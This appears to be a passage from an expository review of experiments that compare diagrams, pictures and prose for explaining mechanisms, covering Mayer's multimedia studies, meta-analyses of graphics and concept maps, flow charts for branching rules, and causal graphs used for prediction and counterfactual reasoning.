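For the second experiment, Bauer and Johnson-Laird designed diagrams that worked more like a puzzle. Each person was a shape, and each city was a slot that only that person's shape would fit. Participants had to complete a path across the page by imagining the shapes in the slots. Julia's shape was a barbell that filled two slots, because she appeared in both statements. For exclusive "or", the shapes had attachments that blocked each other's slots. The 48 Princeton undergraduates worked in four groups of 12. Each group got either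 diagrams or sentences, and the problems were about either people and places or switches and lights.

Students given diagrams reached correct conclusions 74% of the time, compared with 46% for students given sentences, and they took 99 seconds per problem instead of 135. The subject of the problems made no difference. Across both formats, students got 76% of the problems using exclusive "or" right, but only 45% of those using inclusive "or", as the theory predicts, because the inclusive form allows more situations.

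The result is good evidence that a diagram can express disjunction if someone designs shapes for the purpose. It doesn't show that text would do worse, because no group received a written list of the possibilities, which might have helped as much as the puzzle pieces did.

### Two arrows into one effect

Causal graphs have the same trouble with "or". Suppose that two switches, A and B, control a lamp, C:

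A → C ← B

Each arrow usually means that the switch makes a difference to the lamp in at least some circumstances, so the same arrows fit three different devices. In an AND device, the lamp lights only when both switches are on. In an OR device, either switch is enough. In an exclusive-OR device, the lamp lights when exactly one switch is on, as with many staircase lights that have a switch on each floor.

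| A | B | Lamp with AND | Lamp with OR | Lamp with exclusive OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | dark | dark | dark |
| on | off | dark | lit | lit |
| off | on | dark | lit | lit |
| on | on | lit | lit | dark |

Arrows from switches A and B to a lamp don't show whether the lamp follows an AND, OR or exclusive-OR rule. The three rules give the same result only when both switches are off, so a reader can't predict from the arrows alone what turning on A will do while B is off, or whether the lamp is lit when both are on. If both switches are on and someone turns A off, an AND lamp goes out, an OR lamp stays lit, and an exclusive-OR lamp comes on. The arrows also don't show what a dark lamp implies about the switches. Under OR, both must be off, while under AND at least one is off, and under exclusive OR they are either both on or both off.

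A diagram with an arrow from each of two switches to a lamp shows that both switches affect the lamp, but not how their effects combine. There are 16 possible truth tables for two switches and a lamp, and both switches matter in ten of them, so the same diagram fits ten different devices. Many diagrams put a plus sign on an arrow to show that the cause promotes the effect. Plus signs on both arrows narrow the ten to AND and OR. But they can't describe a staircase light with a switch on each floor, because turning on switch A lights the lamp when B is off and puts it out when B is on.

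Engineers show how causes combine by adding a gate, a symbol placed where the arrows meet. The gate adds a node that is neither a cause nor an effect, and readers have to know what its symbol means. Such symbols may not make reasoning easier. In Bauer and Johnson-Laird's first experiment, an arbitrary sign for "or" was no easier to reason from than the word. A wiring diagram may work better, because readers can trace whether current gets through. It shows AND as two switches in a row on one wire and OR as two switches on separate branches.

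A truth table next to the graph also removes the ambiguity, but it doubles in length with every added cause, so ten causes need 1,024 rows. A writer can replace those rows with one sentence, such as "The lamp lights if at least three of the ten switches are on."

### When an arrow is missing

In Shimojima's table, a blank cell means that the printer lacks the function, but readers of a causal graph often have no such rule for a missing arrow. Suppose the graph of the lamp also includes a heater, D, with no arrow from B to D. The missing arrow could mean that someone tested switch B and found no effect on the heater, that nobody tested it, or that the illustrator left out a small effect. A person who wants to turn off B without losing heat would want to know which.

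Even a firm rule that a missing arrow means "no effect" usually covers only direct effects. If warmth from the lamp (C) triggers the thermostat of the heater (D), the graph will have an arrow from C to D and none from B to D, but B still affects the heater through the lamp.

A missing arrow in a diagram can mean that a link was ruled out or that nobody tested it. Text can be ambiguous in the same way, but a writer can easily add "we did not test whether B affects the heater". A diagram could use dashed lines for untested links and crossed-out lines for links that tests ruled out. With ten nodes, however, there are 90 possible arrows, and marking them all would make the diagram unreadable. A grid with causes down the side and effects along the top would show all 90 more legibly, though readers could no longer follow a chain of arrows by eye. The simplest remedy is a caption that explains what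 a missing arrow means. Attribution graphs need one too, because software often removes the weaker links.

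## Do people understand machines and living systems better from text, pictures or both?

Most experiments on machines and living systems have compared text plus pictures with text alone. If the people who get both do better, the pictures helped, but they might have taught nothing by themselves. To find out which format is better on its own, experimenters have to give some people only the pictures and others only the text, which most of these experiments haven't done.

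### Pictures beside a text about brakes and pumps

The psychologist Richard Mayer ran many of the best-known experiments. In 1989, he had students who knew little about car mechanics read a passage about brakes. Across two experiments, the passage came with labelled illustrations, illustrations without labels, labels without illustrations, or neither. Students who saw labelled illustrations recalled more of the explanation of how brakes work, relative to other details in the passage, and solved new problems better. They were no better at recognising the exact wording. Some students had the labels without the illustrations, so the labels alone can't explain the benefit.

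Mayer treats transfer tests as the main measure of understanding. *Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, 1997) gives questions for a lesson on the bicycle pump, such as how to make the pump more reliable, how to make it move more air, and what could be wrong if someone works the handle several times and no air comes out. Scorers count the answers that are both correct and inventive. For the pump that gives no air, they accept a hole in the cylinder or a stuck valve, but not "the pump is broken". To score well, a reader has to search the mechanism for places where it could fail. The scoring also favours people who list many ideas, and it doesn't test whether they could identify the fault in a particular pump.

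In eight studies from Mayer's laboratory, students who received words and pictures produced a median of over 75% more acceptable solutions than students who received only words. Some lessons were printed pages and others were narrated animations. Mayer (2023) reports a median effect on transfer of d = 1.35 over 13 comparisons in *Research Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student with pictures would have outscored about 91% of the students without them.

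In 1990, Mayer and Gallini compared illustrations of brakes, pumps and generators that labelled the parts, showed the steps, or did both. According to Heiser and Tversky's summary, only the illustrations with both parts and steps helped students who knew little about the subject, and none helped students who already knew a lot. One of the pump illustrations has a frame with the handle up and another with it pushed in, so a reader can compare the valves' positions. A single labelled frame would show where the valves are but not when they open. Without labels, a novice might not know which part of the drawing is the inlet valve.

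The illustrations that showed the steps also contained arrows and extra text. The pump illustration, for example, has a caption describing how pushing the handle in closes the inlet valve and forces air out to the hose. Heiser and Tversky point out that this design can't isolate the drawing's effect. Some of the benefit may have come from reading the explanation a second time, in short pieces, next to the parts it describes.

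### How large is the benefit?

A 2020 meta-analysis pooled 39 studies, with 2,103 participants, that compared reading a text alone with reading it alongside graphics. Graphics improved comprehension by an average of g = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader with graphics would outscore about 65% of readers without them.

Results from individual studies ranged from −0.23 to 1.24. Some of this spread is chance, because many studies were small, but the true effects also appear to vary, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.26. If they follow a bell curve around 0.39, about 95% lie between −0.1 and 0.9, and roughly one in 14 is below zero. Adding a picture to a text is therefore likely to help, but not certain to.

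Publication bias could inflate the average, since researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished. If small studies with weak results are missing, a plot of effects against study size should look lopsided. A statistical test found no significant lopsidedness. Adding seven hypothetical studies to make the plot symmetrical lowered the average to 0.28, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.42. The three largest studies, with 66 to 72 people in each group, found effects of 0.45, 0.43 and −0.06, which are not evidence of a bigger benefit than the average.

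Mayer's d of 1.35 is far above this average, partly because it covers only transfer tests and nearly all of his participants were college students learning how something works. The 39 studies also include children reading illustrated stories. Even among these studies, Mayer's experiments stand out. His three entries have effects of 0.83, 0.86 and 1.24, with 14 to 17 students in each group. The interval for the largest effect runs from 0.43 to 2.05, so the benefit could be anywhere from modest to enormous.

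The 13 studies of pictorial diagrams, such as a drawing of a heart with labelled parts, are probably the part of the meta-analysis most relevant to explaining mechanisms. Their average effect was 0.63, compared with 0.37 for ordinary pictures. But studies of different types of graphic also differed in their readers and tests, and after adjusting for this, the researchers could not establish that pictorial diagrams worked better.

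*A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* pools 591 effects from 181 studies that Mayer published with colleagues between 1990 and 2022. Its overall average, g = 0.37, measures something different from the 0.39 because it covers every design principle Mayer tested, such as cutting entertaining but irrelevant details or using a conversational style, and many of those experiments compared two lessons that both had pictures. Adding pictures to words had one of the larger effects among these principles. Effects shrank slightly from year to year.

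### Exact wording, facts and new problems

Mayer's brake experiment suggests that pictures help people use an explanation more than they help them remember its words. In an earlier experiment in 1984, Mayer and colleagues found that diagrams improved comprehension of texts about mechanical and biological systems but worsened word-for-word recall. They suggested that readers use a diagram to build a mental model of the system, then remember the main ideas rather than the exact wording. Mayer also describes a 1981 study of a passage about cameras, in which students who solved problems well tended to remember how a change in one part affected another.

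Pictures can also help retention. In the meta-analysis of Mayer's work, text with diagrams had large and consistent effects on factual questions as well as on inference and transfer. Hendrick notes in *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* that, for all the design principles together, the benefits were larger for inference and transfer than for recalling facts. So the gap between retention and transfer seems clearest for exact wording, which few readers of an explanation need, and may be small for facts when text comes with diagrams.

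The 2020 meta-analysis can't settle the matter. Its researchers wanted to compare recall with application, but too many of the original studies failed to report what their questions tested. They compared question formats instead:

| Type of test | Studies | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 4 | 0.22 | −0.10 to 0.54 |
| Multiple choice | 14 | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.38 |
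| Short answer | 10 | 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.90 |
| More than one type | 8 | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.82 |

Graphics had about three times as large an effect on short-answer tests as on true-or-false or multiple-choice tests. One explanation is that short answers require more understanding. Another is that guessing hides differences between groups. Suppose readers with a picture know the answer to 80% of true-or-false questions, readers without one know 60%, and everyone guesses the rest. Their average scores will be 90% and 80%, so guessing halves the 20-point gap. It also adds random variation to each person's score, which shrinks the effect size further. A study with a true-or-false quiz can therefore easily miss a real benefit.

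### A picture in place of a text

An added picture may help simply because it gives readers more information. Menendez (2026), in *Learning With Diagrams and Visualizations*, notes that few researchers have ruled this out by giving readers without the picture the same information in words, which is hard to do. Even a simple drawing shows the sizes and arrangement of many parts, and a complete description of them would be long and tedious.

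In Mayer's pump lesson, at least, the picture did not just supply the test answers. The narration for the animated version is only two sentences long, but it names the handle, piston, both valves, cylinder and hose, and describes what each valve does on each stroke. Someone who only heard it could still think of a stuck valve as an answer. The animation adds where the valves are, which may make it easier to imagine what happens when one sticks, but a more detailed narration could have described their positions too.

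Hegarty and Just made a more direct comparison in 1993 by teaching college students about a pulley system with a text, an unlabelled diagram, or both. According to Heiser and Tversky, students could learn how the ropes and pulleys were arranged from either format alone, but they needed both to understand how the system moved. In the meta-analysis, the advantage of text with a diagram over text alone was g = 0.97. With 16 students in each group, the interval runs from 0.24 to 1.70.

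Hegarty and Just also recorded readers' eye movements. Readers who had both formats combined the text and the diagram for a few parts of the system at a time, then put these pieces together into a model of the whole. This fits the idea that the drawing shows how the parts are connected, while the text explains what happens when someone pulls the rope. But an imbalance in the experiment could explain the result just as well. Heiser and Tversky observe that in studies like this one, usually only the text explained how the system worked. If the diagram didn't show movement, people who saw only the diagram had to infer what the text stated.

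Arrows can supply some of that information, but Heiser and Tversky's experiment with and without arrows recorded only how students described a drawing in front of them. In *Diagrams and Descriptions in Acquiring Complex Systems*, Heiser and Tversky (2002) tested what students had learned. Each of 147 Stanford students studied a car brake or a bicycle pump using a diagram without arrows, a diagram with arrows, a text about the device's structure, or a text about its function. Students studied the material four times, at their own pace, and then judged 16 statements true or false. Half the statements were about structure (for example, that the small pistons are next to the brake shoes), and half were about function (for example, that the pistons put pressure on the shoes).

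On the eight statements about structure, students made an average of 1.76 errors after studying a diagram and 2.28 after studying a text, a difference that Heiser and Tversky did not find statistically significant. Students who had studied diagrams took longer to answer, 5.1 seconds per statement against 4.2, perhaps because they had to translate a remembered drawing into words. The results for function were more varied:

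| Material studied | Average errors on eight statements about function |
|---|---|
| Text about structure | 3.00 |
| Diagram without arrows | 1.87 |
| Diagram with arrows | 1.75 |
| Text about function | 1.71 |

Guessing every time would produce four errors on average, so students who read about structure learned little about how the device works. Students who saw either diagram made far fewer errors, even though the diagram without arrows also showed only the structure. It seems easier to work out how a brake moves from a drawing of its parts than from a list of where they are, as Larkin and Simon's theory would predict. But students who read a text that explained the function did just as well as those who saw a diagram, so diagrams had no general advantage over text.

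The arrows had almost no effect on how many errors students made, although they had strongly affected how students described the drawings. Arrows may change what people think a drawing is about more than what they can work out from it. The quiz could also have missed a small benefit, because it used true-or-false statements and students made few errors with either diagram.

The better format also depended on the student. Heiser and Tversky split the students in half by their self-rated mechanical ability and knowledge of the device. Students in the upper half made fewer errors about function after studying diagrams than after studying text. Students in the lower half averaged 3.0 errors with diagrams and 2.6 with text, and they matched the upper half only when they read the text about function. The researchers conclude that instructions that use only diagrams will fail some users. Their sketching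 experiment is consistent with this conclusion, because the few students who drew arrows after reading about a device's structure had all rated their mechanical ability as high.

### The circulation of the blood

In a small 2003 experiment, researchers taught 20 people about the human circulatory system, ten from text and ten from diagrams. They asked everyone to self-explain, which means saying aloud what the material means and how each new piece fits with the rest. The people with diagrams did significantly better on the tests afterwards. They also produced more self-explanations and gained more from making them. The researchers suggested that the diagrams reduced the load on working memory, which can hold only a limited amount at once.

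With ten people in each group, a difference has to be at least about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant in a standard test. A significant result in such a small experiment therefore means that either the effect is very large or the experiment overestimated a smaller one. Everyone in the experiment also had to self-explain, so the result may not apply to people who read quietly. People self-explaining from a diagram have to put it into words, whereas people with a text can repeat its sentences.

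Another experiment, with about 150 learners, suggests that the activity can matter more than the format. Learners worked from either text or diagrams, and had to either explain the material or draw it. Neither format led to reliably better comprehension test scores overall. Among learners who drew, those who had text scored significantly higher than those who had diagrams. Among learners who explained, those who had diagrams scored higher, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). In both cases, the results favoured learners who had to translate from one format into the other, perhaps because copying a diagram or paraphrasing text helps less.

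*Learning with Diagrams* (2004) describes a study in which students explained the heart and circulation to themselves as they studied from text alone, text with simple diagrams, or text with detailed diagrams. Diagrams led them to make more inferences but did not affect the other learning processes that the study measured. Readers who draw their own conclusions while studying have more knowledge to apply to new problems, which helps explain why pictures can improve transfer without improving memory for wording.

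### Short lessons, immediate tests and student volunteers

Many of these experiments lasted a few minutes, used one text and tested students straight away. *When more isn't better* notes that research on multimedia design in general relies largely on one-off lessons in formal experiments. A benefit that appears after one short lesson might fade within days, or disappear when students study the same subject for weeks.

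Limited but encouraging evidence suggests that the benefit of adding pictures to text lasts. Menendez describes a 2015 experiment by Schweppe and colleagues, in which undergraduates learned about pulleys from a text with or without a visualisation. Those who had the visualisation remembered and understood more, immediately and two weeks later. This is good evidence that the benefit lasts more than a few minutes, though it comes from a single lesson.

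*When and how to use dual coding effectively in teaching* (Banks, Curran and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on ordinary lessons. It pooled 56 studies of "dual coding", which means using visuals alongside words, in schools with pupils aged 4 to 18. Visuals improved learning on average, but the effect varied considerably between studies. Asking pupils to trace a picture or fill in a diagram did not increase the benefit. Like Mayer's experiments, these studies can't show that pupils would learn more from pictures than from words.

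The reliance on college students is a more serious problem for Mayer's large effects. When a researcher gave middle-school pupils the three kinds of illustration that Mayer and Gallini used, the effect was only 0.22, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.76. In the 2020 meta-analysis, the average was 0.52 for adults, 0.23 for secondary pupils and 0.27 for elementary pupils, although these differences could be due to chance. Banks and colleagues found that secondary-age pupils benefited more than younger ones. Children may not know conventions such as what an arrow means, and they tend to look at parts of a diagram in isolation. Adults who are new to a subject can also struggle with its specialised symbols, so the college results may not carry over to them either.

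Researchers also design their pictures carefully to explain one particular text. Textbooks tend to have more illustrations of lower quality, and in scientific journals, artists often draw the images without involving the scientists or teachers who know what readers need to learn. For this reason, the 2020 meta-analysis warns that its average may be too high for everyday reading material. Even a correct picture of a pump may be of little use if it shows the valves in only one position.

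## Do box-and-arrow diagrams beat prose for processes and causal chains?

Box-and-arrow diagrams are easier than pictures to compare fairly with prose, because a paragraph can contain nearly all the same information. Several research groups have given readers the same causal chains in both formats.

### Kidney stones in space

McCrudden, Schraw and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of causal diagrams on text learning*, used a two-page passage about what space travel does to the human body. It describes five causal sequences, all starting from the lack of gravity. One of them ends in kidney stones:

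less load on the bones → fewer bone-building cells → bone loss → more calcium in the blood → kidneys filter more calcium → higher risk of kidney stones

Prose about this chain usually includes other facts, such as that athletes have heavier bones than other people, so the reader has to pick out the six steps and work out that each causes the next. The diagram shows just those steps, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

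In the first experiment, some people read the passage alone and others studied a causal diagram while reading it. The groups did not differ in their memory for the main ideas, but the people with the diagram understood the five sequences better, even when the researchers controlled for study time. In the second experiment, one group studied only the diagram and the other only the text. McCrudden and colleagues found no difference in memory for either the main ideas or the sequences. The diagram alone evidently taught people something about the causes, though this result doesn't prove that the two formats are equally good.

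A partial replication gave a more favourable result for the diagram. Verbrugge, Stas and Jaspaert (2017), in *Text, images and diagrams as information providers*, translated the materials into Dutch and gave them to 91 secondary-school pupils with an average age of 17. The pupils then listed as many steps of each sequence as they could remember.

| Material studied | Study time | Average share of steps recalled |
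|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 4 minutes | 52% |
| Text and diagram | 8 minutes | 39% |
| Text only | 8 minutes | 34% |
| Text and pictures | 8 minutes | 33% |

Memory for the main ideas was again similar in all groups. For the causal steps, pupils with only the diagram did best in half the time. Their lead over the pupils who had both formats is less certain than the reported p = 0.0015 suggests, because the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.03. The lead came from the four harder sequences, and format made no difference on the easiest one, about muscle loss.

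The test suited the diagram very well because pupils had to give the steps, and the diagram contained little else, while the text ran to 1,171 words. Verbrugge and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the diagram helped because of its structure or because it left out everything irrelevant. They also suspect that pupils given both formats read the text first and only skimmed the diagram.

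In a 2009 follow-up study by some of the researchers who wrote the space passage, people read a text and then studied a causal diagram, studied a list, or read the text again. Compared with rereading, both the diagram and the list helped people recall more steps, solve more transfer problems and do better on questions that connect distant parts of a chain, such as what happens to the calcium that the kidneys filter if the body makes fewer bone-building cells. The researchers attributed the benefit to making the causal steps explicit, which a list can do without arrows.

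Larkin and Simon's account of search would predict that arrows add little to a list when the process is a single chain. Each step has one neighbour before it and one after it, so a list can keep connected steps next to each other. Arrows should matter more when one cause has several effects, or several causes share one effect, because a list then has to separate some causes from their effects.

Better prose can also reduce the advantage of diagrams. Montanero and Lucero (2012) tested five versions of a history text on 338 undergraduates. The version that made the causal structure and order of events clear, with causes before effects, significantly affected what students recalled after a delay. A diagram that beats a poorly organized passage might therefore not beat one that presents the causal chain in order.

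### Does the benefit last?

In *Are the Learning Benefits of Causal Diagrams Durable?* (Carbonneau, Marley and colleagues, 2019), 194 undergraduates read about plate tectonics with or without a causal diagram. Students who had the diagram found the material less difficult and learned more at first, but that advantage had disappeared on delayed tests.

Everyone had already answered the same questions once, and that practice may have helped the students without the diagram to catch up. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a causal diagram by a test taken minutes later. In Schweppe's experiment on pulleys, by contrast, the benefit of a visualisation lasted two weeks. Perhaps a picture of a pulley is easier to remember than a row of boxes, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

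Earlier studies of graphic organisers, which include flow charts, timelines and tables, also had inconsistent results. In 1994, Robinson and Schraw found that the advantage of graphic organisers over outlines disappeared when the test was delayed. A year later, Robinson and Kiewra used a longer text and several displays, and found that a delay hurt people who had studied outlines.

### Concept maps against texts, lists and lectures

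Far more studies have tested concept maps, in which labelled links join ideas. A map might join "ocean acidification" to "growth of coral reefs" with a link labelled "slows". However, many links show only that one thing is a part or a type of another, not a cause of it.

In 2006, Nesbit and Adesope, in *Learning With Concept and Knowledge Maps*, pooled 55 studies with 5,818 participants. People who studied a map did better than people who studied a text (g = 0.39) or an outline or list (g = 0.28). A 2018 update added newer studies, for a total of 142 effects and 11,814 participants. It gives separate figures for people who studied a finished map and people who made their own:

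| Compared with | Studying a map: g (95% interval) | Number of effects | Making a map: g (95% interval) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a text | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.45) | 39 | 0.33 (−0.32 to 0.97) | 5 |
| Writing a text | 0.10 (−0.38 to 0.59) | 3 | 0.48 (0.18 to 0.78) | 10 |
| Studying or making a list | 0.43 (0.07 to 0.78) | 13 | no figure | |
| Studying or making an outline | 0.72 (0.06 to 1.39) | 2 | 0.40 (0.03 to 0.77) | 6 |
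| Lecture or discussion | 1.09 (0.49 to 1.68) | 5 | 1.05 (0.78 to 1.31) | 32 |

The effect of 0.29 for studying a map instead of a text is the most relevant figure for anyone choosing a format. If scores followed a bell curve, the average map reader would outscore about 61% of text readers. The much larger effects against lectures and discussions probably have less to do with boxes and arrows, because a student who draws a map has to decide how the ideas are related, while a student in a lecture may do very little. Nesbit and Adesope made the same point about the large effects in their own data.

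In many of these studies, both groups had a text, and the map was an addition to it. In 16 of the comparisons from 2006, however, one group had only a map and the other had only some other material. The average effect in those 16 was 0.44. Maps can evidently replace prose, at least for the kinds of content that researchers chose to map.

In six studies that compared maps with texts of equivalent content, maps improved recall of central ideas by 0.60 and of details by 0.20, although the results varied widely. Diagrams did not change memory for main ideas in the space-travel experiments, but the main ideas that Verbrugge and colleagues tested were only which parts of the body space travel affects and what the risks are, and readers may pick these up easily from any format. A map's central ideas can be harder to spot in prose, while the person drawing the map can put them in the middle with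 many links.

In the 2006 meta-analysis, maps used as menus for navigating linked pages of text had no detectable advantage over outlines and other aids (g = 0.02). In two comparisons, maps helped students with weak verbal skills (g = 0.44) but not those with strong verbal skills. The authors suggest that short labels and simple links are easier to read than textbook sentences.

A more serious gap is that most of the findings come from tests of memory, and a reader who can list the boxes may be no better at finding a fault. Of the 40 findings about studying maps, 33 came from tests of retention alone and only one from a test of transfer alone. That finding was large, at 0.83, but Nesbit and Adesope concluded that they didn't have enough evidence to say whether maps are especially good for transfer.

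Newer meta-analyses report larger average effects. *Concept mapping in STEM education* pooled 37 studies from 2004 to 2023 and found an overall effect of 0.63, with the best results when students made their own maps. Another, covering 55 studies of school science, found 0.78. Both measure the effect of adding concept mapping to lessons, and neither isolates the effect of reading a map instead of a paragraph.

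### Rules with branches

Prose is at its worst with rules that depend on several conditions. Suppose a garage gives its mechanics this instruction: "Look for a leak if the pedal sinks, provided that the fluid is low, failing which check the seals, but where the pedal is firm, inspect the shoes if the brakes squeal." A flow chart of the same rule looks like this:

```
Does the pedal sink?
 |-- yes --> Is the fluid low?
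 |            |-- yes --> look for a leak
 |            |-- no  --> check the seals
 |
 |-- no  --> Do the brakes squeal?
              |-- yes --> inspect the shoes
              |-- no  --> do nothing
```

A mechanic using the diagram answers two questions and can skip the other branch, while one reading the sentence has to work out which condition "failing which" refers to.

In 1973, Patricia Wright and Fraser Reid compared four ways of presenting complicated rules: official-sounding prose, a list of short sentences, a table and a flow chart. People were slowest and made the most mistakes with the prose. Flow charts led to the fewest errors on hard problems, while tables worked well for easier ones. Both lost much of their advantage when people had to answer from memory. Short sentences were an improvement even without a diagram, so much of the trouble with the prose came from its convoluted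 style.

Another experiment gave 200 people the rules for awarding prizes in a tournament between three teams. The rules appeared as a list with instructions to "go to" another line, as nested "if … then … else" paragraphs, as a table of outcomes, or as a diagram of one of these versions. People understood the table best and the "go to" list worst, especially on complex questions. Diagrams improved the relative performance of the "go to" list but lowered that of the table. Arrows save readers from searching a "go to" list for the next line, but a table doesn't require that search, so redrawing it with arrows only makes it harder to look things up.

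### When the notation fits the question

Psychologists who study programming explain such results with the match-mismatch conjecture. A notation makes some information easy to find and leaves readers to work out other information. People do well on questions that call for the easy-to-find information and badly on questions that call for something else.

The garage's flow chart runs forwards, from conditions to actions. It is convenient for a mechanic who knows the symptoms and wants to know what to do. Someone who asks when to check the seals has to find that box, go back up the chart and collect the conditions on the way. A list that runs backwards, from actions to conditions, gives the answer directly:

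- Look for a leak if the pedal sinks and the fluid is low.
- Check the seals if the pedal sinks and the fluid is not low.
- Inspect the shoes if the pedal is firm and the brakes squeal.
- Do nothing if the pedal is firm and the brakes are quiet.

This list contains the same rule as the chart, but a mechanic may have to read several lines to find the right one.

In *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers* (1977), Green asked professional programmers to trace what a program would do in one experiment and, in another, to work out which conditions had to hold for it to reach a certain point. Forwards structures made the sequence of events relatively easier to work out. In 1984, Gilmore and Green found that backwards structures made it relatively easier to work out the circumstances in which something happens.

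These experiments used text. Researchers can extend the comparison to diagrams by using visual programming languages, in which people build programs out of connected boxes. Whitley, Good and Petre consider these languages an ideal opportunity to study the benefits of diagrams, because researchers can directly compare how people perform with them and with an ordinary textual language.

In 1991, Green, Petre and Bellamy set the match-mismatch conjecture against the belief that visual notations are simply better. They used LabVIEW, a language whose programs resemble circuit diagrams. Programmers took longer to answer questions about the visual programs than about the textual ones. Green and Petre's 1992 follow-up, *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, explains that LabVIEW can express conditions forwards, by nesting them, or backwards, by combining them with "and",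 "or" and "not". Since the language offers both forms, a poor fit between notation and question probably doesn't fully explain the slower answers.

One possible reason is that program text is much tidier than prose. It has indentation, fixed keywords and one statement per line, so a reader knows where to look next. In a dense diagram, the reader has to follow each wire past the others, and related boxes may be far apart. Practice may matter too, as most programmers have read much more text than wiring. The result counts against the idea that drawing connections always makes them easier to follow, but since program text is tidier than prose, it doesn't show that a paragraph would beat a diagram.

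The match-mismatch conjecture may still apply within visual notations. *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture* (Chattratichart and Kuljis, 2001) reports some support for it from experiments with first-year students who worked with graphical programs.

### Questions that suit arrows

Arrows suit questions about what comes next, such as which step follows bone loss, or what to do when the pedal sinks and the fluid is low. They should also help readers find the direct causes of an event, because the arrows from those causes all lead to its box. Recall tests can't show whether people make better predictions and interventions with a causal graph.

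Arrows are less suitable when a reader needs the full set of conditions for an outcome, or the outcome of one combination of conditions. A table or a backwards list puts each combination on its own line. Arrows also seem to add little when a reader wants only a few obvious main points, or when the mechanism is one short chain that a numbered list could show just as well. Six numbered sentences would probably be enough for the kidney stones. A diagram is more useful for showing all five effects of weightlessness, because they can branch from a single box.

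## Do causal graphs help people predict, intervene and reason about what would have happened?

A reader who can list the steps that lead to a kidney stone may still not know how to prevent one. To use a mechanism, people need to work out what to expect and what to change. After an accident, they may also want to know whether it would have happened anyway. A causal graph can help with all three, but readers have to use the arrows differently for each.

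### Three questions about a sinking pedal

Imagine a garage that looks after 1,000 cars. Brake fluid is leaking from 100 of them, 100 have a worn seal, and ten of the cars have both faults. The consequences are:

warning light on ← fluid leak → pedal sinks ← worn seal

The light comes on whenever there is a leak and at no other time. Either fault makes the pedal sink, and nothing else does, so the pedal sinks in 190 cars.

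To make a prediction, the reader starts from an observation. For example, the warning light in one car is off, and a mechanic wants to know how likely the pedal is to sink. The light has no effect on the pedal, but the reader can trace the arrow back from the light to the leak, conclude that there is no leak, and then follow the arrows forward to the pedal. Of the 900 cars without a leak, 90 have a worn seal, so the chance that the pedal sinks is 10%.

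An intervention changes something in the system. Suppose the mechanic picks a car at random and removes the bulb of its warning light. The light is off again, but only because the bulb is gone, so it is no longer evidence about the leak. The reader has to cross out the arrow into the light and follow only the arrows that lead out of it. There are none, so the chance that the pedal sinks is still 19%. An arrow does run from the leak to the pedal, so repairing leaks changes how many pedals sink. If the garage repaired every leak, only 100 pedals would sink.

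A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a pedal sank yesterday, and the driver wonders whether it would have sunk without a leak. The reader first infers the car's likely state from the sinking pedal. Of the 190 cars with sinking pedals, 100 have a worn seal. The reader then imagines the car without a leak, leaves the seal as it was, and follows the arrows forwards. The chance that the pedal would have sunk anyway is 100/190, or 53%. The chance is only 10% for a random car with its leaks repaired, because there is no sinking pedal to suggest a worn seal.

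### Tracing arrows with the graph in view

Predicting, intervening and reasoning about what would have happened all require the reader to trace causal links, and diagrams have a clear advantage over lists for this. Mason (2013), in *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, ran five online studies in which people received the same causal links as text or as a diagram. Most of the studies used a model with six variables and ten links. The text version was a bare list that began "C affects R; C affects H". People could still see the text or diagram while they listed every route from one variable to another and all the causes and effects of a variable.

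In the fourth study, with 215 participants, people with a diagram got an average of 2.01 of these three questions completely right, compared with 1.49 for people with text. They also finished the whole task faster, in a median time of about four and a half minutes rather than seven. The fifth study used a different model and another 215 people, and the averages were 1.77 with a diagram and 1.12 with text. People with diagrams did better mainly because they found more of the routes and variables, which fits Larkin and Simon's account of search.

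Hegarty found that people had more trouble reasoning backwards than forwards about pulleys. But Mason found that people with causal graphs listed causes about as well as effects in both studies. Perhaps an arrow on the page is easy to follow in either direction.

Small changes to the drawing mattered much more. In the second study, one group saw lines with the word "affects" in the middle instead of an arrowhead. They averaged 0.33 out of four, compared with 2.61 for the group with arrows, because many read the links as running both ways. When Mason moved the word to the end of the line and tested readers on its meaning beforehand, they did about as well as readers of the list, but worse than readers of arrows. In an earlier experiment that Mason describes, people took almost twice as long with a graph that ran right to left as with one that ran left to right, but were similarly accurate.

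Diagrams were no better than text at helping people explain why two variables were correlated. In the fourth study, 45% of people with a diagram and 42% of people with text noticed that a third variable caused both. Readers need the same insight to infer the sinking pedal from the warning light. Many who noticed the common cause also mistakenly thought that a common effect could explain the correlation. In the garage example, leaks and worn seals both make the pedal sink, but worn seals are equally frequent in cars with and without leaks.

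The advantage of diagrams also disappeared when Mason gave the variables real names. In the first study, 160 people answered four questions about either letters or the effects of combat on veterans, such as injury, psychological distress and smoking:

| | Letters | Real names |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Diagram | 2.64 | 1.54 |

This result deserves some caution because the question about effects always came after the one about causes, and many people who saw the diagram with real names answered it as if it were the same question again. But the pattern remained when Mason left out the question about effects. A conflict with what people already believed is not an obvious explanation, since the links were the same in all four versions and had seemed plausible to people in a pilot test. Mason suggests that familiar words may encourage people to read a diagram quickly and intuitively,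 which would explain why they missed some answers.

### Policy problems, diagnosis and control

Studies by Easterday and colleagues, which Mason summarises, are closer to how people use causal graphs outside a laboratory. Participants reasoned about a public policy problem using a text, a text with a causal diagram, or a text from which they drew their own diagram. Those who received a diagram did best. On a later problem presented only as text, those who had drawn their own diagrams did best, followed by those who had received one, then those who had only had text. Drawing a diagram may therefore hurt people's performance on the first problem but teach them a method they can reuse. However, the text group had less information than the others, so we can't conclude from the first result that the same information works better as a diagram.

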